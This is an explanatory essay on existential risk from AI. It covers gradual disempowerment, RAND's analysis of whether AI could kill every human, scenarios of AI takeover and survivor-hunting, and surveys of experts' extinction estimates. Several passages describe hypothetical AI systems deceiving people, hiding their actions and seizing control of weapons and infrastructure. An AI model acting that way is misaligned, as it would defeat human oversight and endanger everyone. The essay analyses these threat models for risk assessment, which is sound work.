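An AI would give up much less by keeping people alive than by leaving them the whole planet. Yudkowsky calculates that eight billion human bodies run on about 800 gigawatts, roughly five millionths of the power in the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Growing their food takes far more energy, because crops capture only a small part of the light that falls on them. Even so, an AI that cared about people could keep them alive without giving up much.

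### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose control without any AI seizing it. Amadori and colleagues mention accounts in which people gradually cede control to AI systems that replace them in economic, political and social roles. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, develops this idea. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they can't function without them. Employers need workers, who can quit or strike, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, who can refuse to cooperate. If AI systems took over these roles, people would lose much of their influence, even if nobody intended that.

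Suppose a government gets 80 per cent of its revenue from taxes on people's wages and spending. It has a strong financial reason to keep them healthy, educated and willing to pay. If AI companies later supply 80 per cent of the revenue instead, a new power station may do more for the budget than a new school. The companies can spend their profits on lobbying for favourable laws, and AI-written news can persuade voters that those laws are fair. As people lose influence in one area, they become less able to resist losing it in another. Any country that kept people in charge might also fall behind its rivals.

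Kulveit and colleagues think this process could permanently disempower humanity. Aligning each AI system with its user might not prevent it, because every user could have good reasons to hand a little more work to AI.

When the paper appeared, Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, doubted that this kind of failure was plausible if developers could align individual AI systems with people's intentions at little cost. He argued that people could ask such systems for warnings and advice, and use them to defend their interests. He was more worried that a few people would use AI to seize power.

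Other critics expect people to keep their influence through ownership. Amadori and colleagues describe a "replacement doctrine", whose adherents think AI will take over much human work without transforming civilisation. Even adherents who expect almost complete automation think people will remain in the economy as consumers and owners of capital. But the World Inequality Report for 2022 estimated that the poorest half of the world's adults owned about 2 per cent of its wealth. Most people could not live on their investments unless governments redistributed much of the income from AI.

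Greenblatt's objection is a reason to think people are less likely to lose their influence without noticing. The objection is weaker if the most capable systems obey companies and governments rather than ordinary citizens, because citizens may then notice the loss but be unable to respond. States that live on oil revenue are a partial test of the argument, because they depend less on their citizens' taxes and work. Norway has remained a democracy, but it already was one when it found oil. Saudi Arabia spends much of its oil income on its citizens, who don't elect their rulers. This suggests that people can live comfortably under a government that doesn't need them, though they may have little say in what it does.

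### Conditions for survival and extinction

People would survive and keep control of their future only if a dominant AI respected their choices as well as their lives. It would have to let them make decisions it considered mistaken, including a decision to switch it off. An AI that remained obedient could also leave people in control, but only if it obeyed institutions that ordinary people could influence.

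Survival without control requires much less. The AI might find people useful, care about them without respecting their wishes, or have needs too limited to threaten their food and land. Human institutions could also keep supporting people they no longer depended on. Any such protection would have to last. If the chance of losing it were 1 per cent a year, it would have only about a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century.

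Humans would probably go extinct if the AI's expansion took what they needed to live and nothing gave it a reason to leave them enough. For that to happen, people's work would have to be worth less to the AI than the resources needed to keep them alive, the AI would have to care too little about them to give up even a tiny share of its resources, and no other AI or human group could be strong enough to protect them. An AI might also decide to kill everyone because it saw people as a threat, even if it had no use for their land. In either case, it would have to reach people everywhere in the world.

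## Could AI kill every human?

Humans would be much harder to wipe out than the moa because they are numerous, widely spread and able to eat many kinds of food. They can also recognise a danger and respond to it. Researchers who have looked for ways AI could overcome these obstacles have not ruled out extinction, but they found no easy way for AI to cause it.

### Why humans would be hard to wipe out

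A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave about 800,000 alive. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, estimates that a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. A catastrophe would have to kill more than 99.9999 per cent of humanity to leave fewer than 5,000 people. Those survivors would probably have neighbours, because disasters often spare whole islands or valleys. If they lived alone and far apart, many would never find a partner.

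Unlike moa, people can also work out what is killing them. During the 1918 influenza pandemic, the governor of American Samoa kept infected ships away, and nobody there died of it. Officials in nearby Western Samoa let an infected ship dock, and about a fifth of the people there died.

Humans have survived ice ages, plagues and huge volcanic eruptions. But *Extinction of the human species*, a scholarly review of possible causes, warns that some disasters in the Earth's past might have wiped out humans if they had happened today. It concludes that extinction may seem unlikely but can't be ruled out. Past survival is also weak evidence that humans would survive a hostile AI because, unlike a volcano or a virus, it could search for survivors.

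### RAND's search for a route to extinction

In May 2025 RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Vermeer led the study with an engineer and a mathematician. All three were sceptical. They started with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was "conclusively an extinction threat", and tried to disprove it. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would want to. They did not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction, however many people died.

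They examined three routes. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report's conclusion on each.

| Route | RAND's conclusion | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | No plausible way for AI to cause extinction | People are too numerous and too widely spread |
| Pathogens | Unclear whether extinction is likely, but impossible to rule out | Some communities would isolate themselves |
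| Geoengineering (deliberately changing the climate) | A true extinction threat, though AI's part in it is unclear | An AI would have to hide a huge industrial effort |

Vermeer writes that even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads, some people would probably survive the explosions, the fallout and the cold that followed. The fires would put less ash into the air than the impact that killed the dinosaurs did, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland.

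The team took pathogens more seriously because deliberate design might remove some of the limits on natural diseases. But an AI would still have to reach people who, like the people of American Samoa, had cut themselves off.

RAND's team thought ordinary climate change would not cause extinction, because people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases warm the planet far more than carbon dioxide does, and enough of them could leave nowhere habitable. RAND called this a "potential falsification" of its hypothesis. People could in principle release these gases without AI, though, so the finding mainly shows that humans are less secure than one would expect from the size of their population.

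RAND concluded that an AI would fail to kill every human unless it met four requirements. It would need extinction as its objective, control over the physical systems that create the threat, and the ability to persuade or deceive people while hiding its actions. It would also have to keep running after the people who maintained it were dead. An AI that killed power-station workers before it could replace them would soon lose its electricity.

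AI systems in late 2026 do not meet the last requirement. The leading models could hardly get a simulated robot to put dishes in a rack, let alone repair a power grid. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged that current systems could not even cause humanity to lose control. But companies are trying to build more capable robots and more independent AI for ordinary commercial reasons, so this protection may not last.

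### Does extinction have to be the goal?

It is more doubtful that an AI would have to aim at human extinction to cause it. People wiped out the snail of Lake Pețea without wanting it dead, and Nate Soares expects something similar from AI. IBTimes UK's *AI Expert Says He Stopped Saving for Retirement* reports his warning that a superintelligence could reshape the planet around its own objectives and make it uninhabitable for humans.

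RAND's requirement is reasonable for the three routes it studied, because each would take deliberate and sustained effort. It does not cover an AI whose factories and power stations gradually replace farmland. People would notice this and try to stop it, so this kind of unintended extinction could happen only if the AI had already become too powerful to stop.

A person could also give an AI the objective of killing everyone. Nielsen argues in *ASI existential risk* (2025) that the main danger is the power superintelligence would confer, including easier access to dangerous technologies, rather than a machine that escapes control. Nielsen thinks many people wrongly dismiss existential risk because they find a rogue machine implausible. But very few people want everyone dead, including themselves, and anyone who did would still face the other obstacles RAND describes.

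### How an adversary differs from a disaster

An intelligent adversary could combine several methods. If two disasters each left one person in 10,000 alive, and the second struck survivors at random, about 80 of the world's eight billion people would remain. In reality, a remote island that escaped the first disaster might well escape the second too, but an adversary could choose a second method to reach the people the first had missed.

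RAND accepts much of this. Its report says that a capable adversary might use several methods together, and that survivors of one catastrophe would be more vulnerable to the next. Even a population large enough to recover might therefore die out later. The study assessed the three routes separately, so its conclusions do not show whether all three combined could cause human extinction.

An adversary could also keep looking for survivors. Suppose 1,000 isolated communities remain after a catastrophe, and each one has a 50% chance each year of being found and destroyed by an AI. On average, about one is left after ten years, and the chance that any lasts twenty years is about one in 1,000.

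This example assumes that the last communities are as easy to find as the first. Hiding could give people much more time, but it would be a poor permanent defence against an AI that kept searching. If the AI had only a 5 per cent chance of finding each of ten hidden communities in any year, the chance that at least one lasted twenty years would be about 99 per cent. The chance that at least one lasted a century would be about 6 per cent, unless the survivors had founded new communities.

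Time could also help people fight back. RAND's analysts argued that an extinction threat would develop over a long period, giving humanity a chance to respond, according to IBTimes UK. That chance depends on preparation. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes RAND exercises about a robot insurgency in which participants prioritized resilient infrastructure, rapid analysis of AI and cyberattacks, and a detailed response plan made before the crisis. But if an AI already controlled communications and most industry, delay would help the AI more than its opponents.

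### Must pessimists explain how it would happen?

In Bio(un)ethical's *Evidence, uncertainty, and existential risk*, the philosopher David Thorstad discusses reasons to think people overestimate existential risk. He objects that claims of extinction come with too little detail, which is often true of public accounts. Axios lists biological or chemical weapons, a cyberattack on infrastructure, and a concentration of power that brings down civilisation. Each could be a terrible disaster, but the list does not explain why nobody would survive.

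The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on such dangers, gives the usual answer to the study in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It argues that RAND tried to predict the plans of something far more intelligent than its researchers, and gave no reason why an AI would limit itself to three methods. A reader objected that even a superintelligence would have a limited set of tools, and asked for one concrete strategy that RAND had missed. The Observatory replied that an AI already in control could order people to make weapons or kill one another, as rulers have done in past genocides.

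Chess shows when it is reasonable to predict defeat without predicting the moves. The Elo rating system estimates a player's average score as

*E* = 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

where *d* is how many rating points the player is ahead, a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. A player who is 800 points ahead should score about 0.99. A spectator can make this prediction without knowing a single move in advance, because the ratings summarise many earlier games played under the same rules.

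Humanity has never faced a superintelligence, and the two sides would not start with equal resources. Even the best chess player can't checkmate anyone with only a king. An AI's chances would similarly depend on what it controlled as well as how well it planned.

Pessimists therefore don't have to provide a complete plan, which would be dangerous to publish if it worked. But they should explain how an AI could get what any plan would require, such as electricity, repairs and a way to reach isolated people. They can fairly answer "It would think of something" when asked about the AI's exact moves, but that doesn't explain how power stations would be repaired after everyone was dead.

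The value of a failed search for a method depends on how good the searchers are. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a future AI could kill everyone, and a team looks for a workable method and finds none. If the team had a 60 per cent chance of finding a method if one existed, and a 10 per cent chance of believing it had found one when none existed, the estimate should fall to about 31 per cent. If its chance of finding a real method was only 15 per cent, the estimate should fall only to about 49 per cent. The Observatory in effect assumes that RAND had a similarly low chance of finding a real method. That is plausible for technologies nobody has invented, but less so for basic limits such as the need for energy.

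The claim that AI could kill every human becomes impossible to check if every objection is answered by saying that a stronger opponent would find a way. Danaher's *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* compares some arguments about superintelligence with a defence of belief in God. Sceptical theists hold that suffering which seems pointless is not evidence against a good God, because humans can't expect to understand God's reasons. Similarly, if a dangerous AI would hide its intentions perfectly, good behaviour can never be evidence that an AI is safe. If it could also overcome any physical obstacle by unknown means, no study of those obstacles could be reassuring.

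The Observatory admits that calculations could do little to prove or disprove its scenario. But pessimists could make their claim easier to test by stating what would change their minds. They might, for example, lower their estimate if robots still could not run a power grid and its supply chain without human help after many years of effort. Sceptics should also state what would change their minds, because if they simply demand "conclusive" proof of an extinction threat, it could come too late.

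If people can't foresee a superintelligence's methods, they also can't foresee all the ways it might fail, or what other AI systems might do to defend humans. This unpredictability is a good reason to be uncertain, but it does not by itself make extinction likely.

### Taking control without killing everyone

Disempowering humanity would require far less killing than extinction. The Observatory uses the German conquest of the Netherlands in 1940 as an example. The bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people in a country of nine million, or about one in 8,000, and the country then surrendered. Including the soldiers who died in the fighting, the share was still well below 0.1 per cent.

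The Netherlands regained its independence in 1945 because Allied armies defeated Germany. To disempower humanity permanently, an AI would have to prevent any similar recovery. If it controlled every major power, there would be no outside army to liberate people. The Dutch example shows that a conquest may require few deaths, but it doesn't show that an AI could keep control afterward.

An AI seeking control would not have to meet all of RAND's requirements. It would mainly need enough control over weapons, communications and essential supplies to make resistance hopeless, or enough influence to make people stop wanting to resist. It would not need to want people dead, and it could leave them running the power stations as long as they obeyed. It also would not have to find every remote village, because a few free villages could hardly retake the rest of the world.

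Once in control, an AI that wanted to kill everyone could take centuries to do it and would no longer have to hide its actions. The obstacles RAND identified are therefore better evidence against sudden extermination than against extinction long after a takeover.

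## What do surveys of experts and forecasters find?

Nobody can calculate the probability that AI will end humanity, so researchers have asked people who may be able to estimate it. About half of the AI researchers in the latest AI Impacts survey gave at least a 10 per cent chance to human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median superforecaster (someone with a record of unusually accurate short-term predictions) put the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 at 0.38 per cent. The two groups disagree, but their answers are not directly comparable because the survey question also covered loss of power.

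### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the 2023 survey. They invited everyone they could contact who had published in the previous year at any of five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. Of the about 20,000 people they invited, 2,778 took part.

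The main question about extinction asked how likely respondents thought it was that progress in AI would lead to human extinction or to a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity as a whole. The question had no deadline. The 1,321 people who answered this version gave a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high answers. If nine people answered 0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 10, 15, 40 and 70 per cent, for example, the median would be 5 and the mean 16.

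AI Impacts randomly assigned the other respondents one of two similar questions. One covered only the next hundred years, and the other only extinction or disempowerment that resulted from people's inability to control advanced AI.

AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 responses, a rate of 10 per cent. It then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. The median answer to the main question was now 10 per cent and the mean 18.3 per cent. Across all three versions, 51 per cent of respondents gave at least 10 per cent, and 26 per cent gave at least 25 per cent.

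Opinion changed less than the doubling of the median suggests. People tend to answer in round numbers such as 5 and 10 per cent, so the median can jump from one to the other when a few people change their minds. In 2023, 47 per cent of those who received the main version had already answered 10 per cent or more, so a few more such answers were enough to move the median.

In every wave, AI Impacts has also asked respondents to assume that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100 per cent between five long-run outcomes for humanity. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the median for the worst outcome, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", was 5 per cent in 2016. It was the same in 2022 and 2023. Between the summer of 2022 and the autumn of 2023, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT, researchers' estimate of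 when there would be an even chance of such machines moved 13 years earlier, but their mean probability for the worst outcome fell from 14 to 9 per cent.

In 2023, 68 per cent of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still gave the worst outcome at least a 5 per cent chance. More than half of all respondents attributed other people's worries about AI largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of the research. AI Impacts also listed eleven traits that some leading AI systems might have by 2043. Respondents rated "take actions to attain power" the least likely, and it was the only trait with a median rating below an even chance. Carlsmith's argument for existential risk depends on AI systems having this trait.

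### How the result gets misquoted

AI Impacts asked researchers how likely human extinction or permanent disempowerment was, but people often report the answers as if the question covered only extinction. On TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), a public affairs programme in Washington State, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute said the median view among researchers was something like "a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". The 10 per cent is right, but it includes disempowerment. A researcher would answer 10 per cent if they gave extinction a probability of 1 per cent and disempowerment without extinction 9 per cent, or if they gave extinction 10 per cent and thought survival without power was impossible. The results don't show how many respondents were closer to the first view.

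Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* made the same mistake with the 2023 result. The headline also presents a median as a shared opinion. The 5 per cent figure was the middle answer, and many researchers gave a far lower or far higher one.

Another survey gives the same figure for a broader category of harm, which can add to the confusion. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that more than 270 experts consulted by the MIT AI Risk Initiative put the chance of catastrophic harm within five years at 10 per cent, unless developers introduced more safeguards. The survey counted more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses as catastrophic. Hurricane Katrina cost more than $100 billion in 2005, so an event could qualify without threatening humanity.

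### Who answers the survey

Nine out of ten researchers whom AI Impacts invited in 2024 did not respond, and critics suspect that worried researchers are more likely to take part. In the most extreme case, if every non-respondent would have put the risk below 10 per cent, only about 5 per cent of all invited researchers would put it at 10 per cent or more. The response rate can't rule this out, so the survey's value depends on other evidence about who takes part.

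*FAQ*, Grace's set of replies to critics, provides some of this evidence from the 2023 wave, when 15 per cent responded. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and AI Impacts paid respondents about $50 each. Of those who answered any questions, 95 per cent finished, so few gave up when they reached the questions about risk. About 15 per cent of people who looked at the questions left without answering, but they could see only the first three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction.

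Her best evidence that campaigners for AI safety did not produce the 2023 median comes from respondents who had thought only a little or very little about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. They gave a median of 5 per cent for extinction or disempowerment, the same as everyone else. Only about 10 per cent of respondents said these impacts had been a particular interest of theirs.

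Some researchers may refuse to take part because they dislike the survey or the people behind it. Grace knows of a few cases, and a very small informal poll suggested that such people might make up 10 per cent of non-respondents, though she doubts the figure is that high. Even if it were, and all of them put the risk below 10 per cent, the share of researchers who put it at 10 per cent or more would fall only from 47 to about 43 per cent. Other gaps in the sample bias the results in different directions. Women were about a third less likely than average to take part and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People with first degrees from Asia were also less likely to respond, but they gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment.

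These replies make a large bias in 2023 unlikely. They are weaker evidence about 2024, when the response rate was lower. The researchers who ran the 2024 survey also think it probably included too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts samples from. Those employees know the most advanced systems best, but their careers, and often their shares, depend on AI's success, so it is hard to say how including more of them would change the result.

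The survey has also drawn criticism because Open Philanthropy, which funds AI safety work, helped pay for the 2023 wave. Grace replies that such surveys have been easy to fund, so she has little reason to please any one funder. She is defending her own work, but AI Impacts has published the 2023 questions and anonymised data, so outsiders can check her figures.

In 2019 Baobao Zhang and colleagues asked about the same five outcomes in a survey of 524 researchers who had published at two of the conferences that AI Impacts uses. The median probability for an extremely bad outcome was 2 per cent. AI Impacts found 5 per cent both before and after that survey, so a general change in opinion is unlikely to explain the difference. Because so many respondents gave round numbers, small differences between the samples may be enough to explain it.

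### Do the answers depend on the wording?

AI Impacts asks several versions of its questions because small changes in wording can change the answers. In 2023, the median answer to the questions about extinction and disempowerment was at least 5 per cent in every version, and this consistency is the main defence of the result.

The answers to the different versions are not entirely consistent, however. The median was 10 per cent for the version about people's inability to control AI, but 5 per cent for the main version. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction or disempowerment, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined. The difference could be chance, since 51 per cent of the group asked about control gave at least 10 per cent, as did 47 per cent of the group asked the main version.

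The means are further apart, at 16.2 per cent for extinction or disempowerment among respondents to the main version and 9 per cent for an "extremely bad" outcome across the whole survey. The question about an "extremely bad" outcome should produce higher answers, because it covers other disasters too and assumes that AI has already overtaken people at every task. Some respondents may not have considered disempowerment extremely bad, and others may have lowered their answer to leave room for the four other outcomes.

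Wording has even larger effects on predicted dates. In 2024, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked about every occupation instead, the date for a 50% chance was 2098. An occupation is largely a collection of tasks, so the two dates should be close, but they are 56 years apart, and AI Impacts does not know why.

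Grace and her colleagues acknowledge that AI researchers are not trained forecasters. In 2023, their respondents gave AI an even chance of being able to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one with a million-dollar prize, within 27 years (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024, preprint). OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem less than three years after the survey.

People who rarely work with small probabilities may also write 5 per cent when they mean something far less likely. Ezra Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute asked college graduates about existential risk from AI in different ways. When the question included examples of very unlikely events and their odds, the answers were lower by a factor of nearly a million, roughly the difference between 5 per cent and one in 20 million.

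Nobody has shown how AI researchers would answer if they first saw a list of very unlikely events. They may be less easily swayed, since they use mathematics every day. Grace and colleagues also point out that respondents who had thought more about AI risk gave higher probabilities. If inexperience with unlikely events were the problem, practice should have lowered their estimates. But people who already believe the risk is high have more reason to think about it, which weakens this argument.

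Grace argues that the numbers disprove the common belief that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction. She does not claim that they are reliable forecasts, but argues that policymakers have to rely on somebody's guesses anyway. Her first point would hold even if the true median were 2 per cent, but the survey is much less useful for judging whether the risk is closer to 1 per cent or 10 per cent.

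### The forecasting tournament of 2022

Karger and colleagues invited both specialists and superforecasters to their tournament and encouraged them to exchange arguments. The tournament is a better test than the AI Impacts surveys of whether different kinds of expert disagree, because everyone answered the same question. Karger and colleagues also asked about extinction alone, which they defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive.

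The median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3 per cent among AI experts and 0.38 per cent among the 88 superforecasters. Specialists in nuclear and biological risks gave 2 per cent, and 15 people who studied existential risk in general gave 4.75 per cent. The AI experts' median is imprecise because there were few of them. Its 95 per cent confidence interval was 0.49 to 10 per cent, compared with 0.10 to 0.75 per cent for the superforecasters.

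Both groups thought a smaller catastrophe was much more likely than extinction. The median AI expert gave a 12 per cent chance that, by 2100, AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years, and the median superforecaster gave 2.13 per cent. Both groups evidently expected most such disasters to leave survivors, which is consistent with RAND's later finding that killing everyone would be very hard.

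### The 2026 panel

The institute has since set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a permanent panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The panel was surveyed about major risks between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The Greek site Insider.gr, relaying a Bloomberg article, reports the median probabilities given for an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity. Experts gave 0.3 per cent by 2030, 2 per cent by 2050 and 5 per cent by 2100. Superforecasters gave 0.1, 0.88 and 2.4 per cent for the same dates.

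The superforecasters' figure for 2100 was almost the same as in the tournament four years earlier, despite the advances in AI since then. The experts' figure was less than half what it had been in the tournament. The institute had recruited a different group of experts, so the drop does not mean that experts had become less worried.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts thought much of the risk depended on how fast AI improves. Their median estimate of the probability of such a catastrophe by 2100 was 2 per cent if AI in 2030 was still only a capable assistant, and 10 per cent if it could by then match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. Two people who agree about how dangerous a superhuman AI would be can therefore give very different overall estimates because they disagree about when it will arrive. The forecasters also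 disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead governments to act before one killed a tenth of humanity.

Superforecasters take some dangers from AI seriously. Their median probability that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050 was 70 per cent, higher than the experts' 62 per cent. The main difference is that superforecasters expect such harm to stop far short of a global catastrophe.

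None of these questions directly measures existential risk, because they count disasters that humanity could recover from and leave out a takeover in which nobody died.

The institute asked the panel's experts what share of the panel would later say that a scenario of rapid AI progress matched the world best, and their average answer was 23 per cent. *Introducing LEAP*, the post that announced the panel, at first presented this prediction about other people's opinions as the probability of rapid progress by 2030. The institute corrected the wording after criticism from a blogger known as titotal.

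### Safety leaders and everyday concerns

People who work on AI safety give much higher figures. In a February 2026 survey of 59 leaders in the field, the median estimate of the risk was 25 per cent. People in the field know the arguments for existential risk better than most AI researchers do, but many chose this work because they already found those arguments convincing, so surveying them is a poor way to find out how large the risk is.

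In a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern in response to an open-ended question, according to Portfolio. A researcher can give extinction a 10 per cent chance and still worry more about something that is already happening, so this result doesn't show that the others consider extinction unlikely. The 2024 AI Impacts survey found similar priorities, with 83 per cent of respondents considering the spread of false information a substantial or extreme concern, while fewer than half said the same of a powerful AI with badly set goals.

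The larger survey, by O'Donovan and colleagues, also has weaknesses. Grace notes that only 4 per cent of those invited responded and that the organisers apparently excluded a fifth of completed questionnaires. She has an interest in the comparison because she runs a competing survey, but a 4 per cent response rate does leave even more room for bias than the 10 per cent in the latest AI Impacts survey.

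Newspapers and websites ran small polls in the autumn of 2026. The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 researchers and experts about the risk that AI would cause extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of human control, before 2050. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg put the risk between 60 and 80 per cent, others called it low, and a third group said that nobody knew enough to give a number, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*. Large surveys tend to miss that last answer because respondents have to enter a percentage.

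The news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers in early October. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30.4 per cent found it very plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33.3 per cent found it somewhat plausible. With so few respondents, the first figure could be off by about nine points even if Cybernews had chosen them at random. "Plausible" is also vague, and one person might use it for a risk of 1 per cent and another for 40 per cent. In a 2022 survey of 327 language-technology researchers, 36 per cent agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe at least as bad as all-out nuclear war this century. The two polls asked about different events and deadlines, so they do not show that concern has grown.

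### Different people or different questions?

| Survey | Who answered | When | Number | Event | Deadline | Result (median unless stated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | AI researchers | October 2023 | 1,321 | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None | 5% |
| AI Impacts | AI researchers | December 2024 | 1,580 in the whole survey | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None | 10% |
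| Tournament | AI experts | 2022 | Part of a group of 59 specialists | Extinction | 2100 | 3% |
| Tournament | Superforecasters | 2022 | 88 | Extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel | AI experts | May–June 2026 | – | AI kills at least a tenth of humanity | 2100 | 5% |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel | Superforecasters | May–June 2026 | – | AI kills at least a tenth of humanity | 2100 | 2.4% |
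| MIT AI Risk Initiative | AI experts | 2026 | More than 270 | Over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses | Five years | 10% (reported estimate) |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | AI researchers | Published 2025 | More than 4,000 | Existential risk is the respondent's main concern | – | 3% of respondents |

The AI researchers' 10 per cent in 2024 is about 26 times the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent. Part of that gap is real disagreement, since AI experts in the tournament answered the same question as the superforecasters and their median was eight times as high. The AI Impacts figure is about three times the AI experts' median. Its question included disempowerment and had no deadline, which should raise the answers, but the respondents were also different people answering two years later. Both ratios are rough because the AI experts' median was so imprecise.

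Estimates can vary as much with the event being forecast as with the group making the forecast. In the tournament, AI experts considered a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity four times as likely as extinction, and superforecasters considered it nearly six times as likely. On the 2026 panel, superforecasters gave a 70 per cent chance of a harmful event by 2050, but less than a 1 per cent chance of a global catastrophe by then.

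*Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes how the institute brought together 22 forecasters and specialists with opposing views. The concerned group put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, while the sceptics put it at 0.12 per cent. The institute chose the participants because they disagreed, so these figures don't show how common either view is. Participants looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds, but neither group moved much towards the other during the project. Their estimates were much closer for a wider range of severe harms over the next thousand years, including extinction and large falls in population or well-being. The concerned group gave a median of 40 per cent and the sceptics 30 per cent.

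## How much can a probability of extinction tell us?

A stated probability that AI will end humanity shows how worried someone is. Two such figures can be compared only if they refer to the same event and the same period. People in the field call the figure p(doom) and often quote it without defining "doom" or giving a time frame. Even a carefully defined figure depends largely on judgement, and critics doubt that governments should use it at all.

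### What the personal estimates refer to

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger of Anthropic wrote that AI "could kill all humans" and put the chance above 10 per cent "within the next decade", according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. Geoffrey Hinton then told the BBC that 10 per cent was "not unreasonable", but that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". The economist Tim Harford quotes both remarks in *The problem with P(doom)* (2026). The science writer Philip Ball makes clear in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that Hinton was responding to Hubinger's estimate, so the two men were talking about the same event and the same ten years.

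| Who | Figure | Event | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | Above 10% | AI kills all humans | Next ten years |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10% is "not unreasonable" | As for Hubinger | As for Hubinger |
| Joseph Carlsmith | Above 10% | AI permanently disempowers humanity | By 2070 |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 10–25% | A catastrophic outcome | None quoted |
| Elon Musk | About 20% | "Doom" | None quoted |
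| Roman Yampolskiy | 99.99% | "Doom" | None quoted |
| Yann LeCun | "A lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | "Doom" | None quoted |

The last four rows come from Axios, which warns that some people use "doom" to mean extinction and others use it to mean the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control. Yampolskiy is clearly far more pessimistic than LeCun, but nobody can tell from these figures whether Musk is more worried than Hubinger.

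Two other safety researchers have given higher figures than Hubinger's. Nate Soares puts the risk above 50 per cent within a decade, and Geoffrey Irving puts it at about half. Hubinger gave only a minimum, so his estimate might be closer to theirs than it looks. If Irving had a longer period or a wider range of outcomes in mind, that could also explain some of the gap between his figure and Hubinger's.

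A 10 per cent chance of extinction over ten years would grow to about 22 per cent by 2050 and 54 per cent by 2100 if the risk were the same every year, but it would stay at 10 per cent if the danger ended after the first decade. Some estimates for different periods can be compared without assuming how the risk changes over time. Extinction by 2036 would also be extinction by 2100, so Hubinger must put the risk by 2100 above 10 per cent too. He therefore disagrees with the median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament, who put it at 0.38 per cent.

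Other people shortened the period when they repeated Hubinger's estimate. A summary in the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* gives the period as "this decade", and the newsletter writer Amanda Shendruk (2026) writes "by 2030" in *Stop trusting the extinction math*. At a constant yearly risk, a 10 per cent chance in four years would be about 23 per cent in ten years, more than twice the minimum Hubinger gave.

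Definitions can matter even more. In *There’s ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, the podcast host Prakash Narayanan told the interviewer Liron Shapira that his probability of doom by 2050 was "literally zero". He also gave a 5 per cent chance that by then every human body would have been discarded for a silicon replacement, which many people would call extinction.

### How Carlsmith built his number

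Carlsmith gave each of his six premises a probability, assuming in each case that the earlier ones were true, and multiplied them.

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People will be able to build, at a feasible cost, AI that can plan, understands power and beats the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% | 65% |
| There will be strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
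| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some systems in use will seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| That will be an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

He published the result, about 5 per cent, in April 2021. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10 per cent, without giving new figures for the premises.

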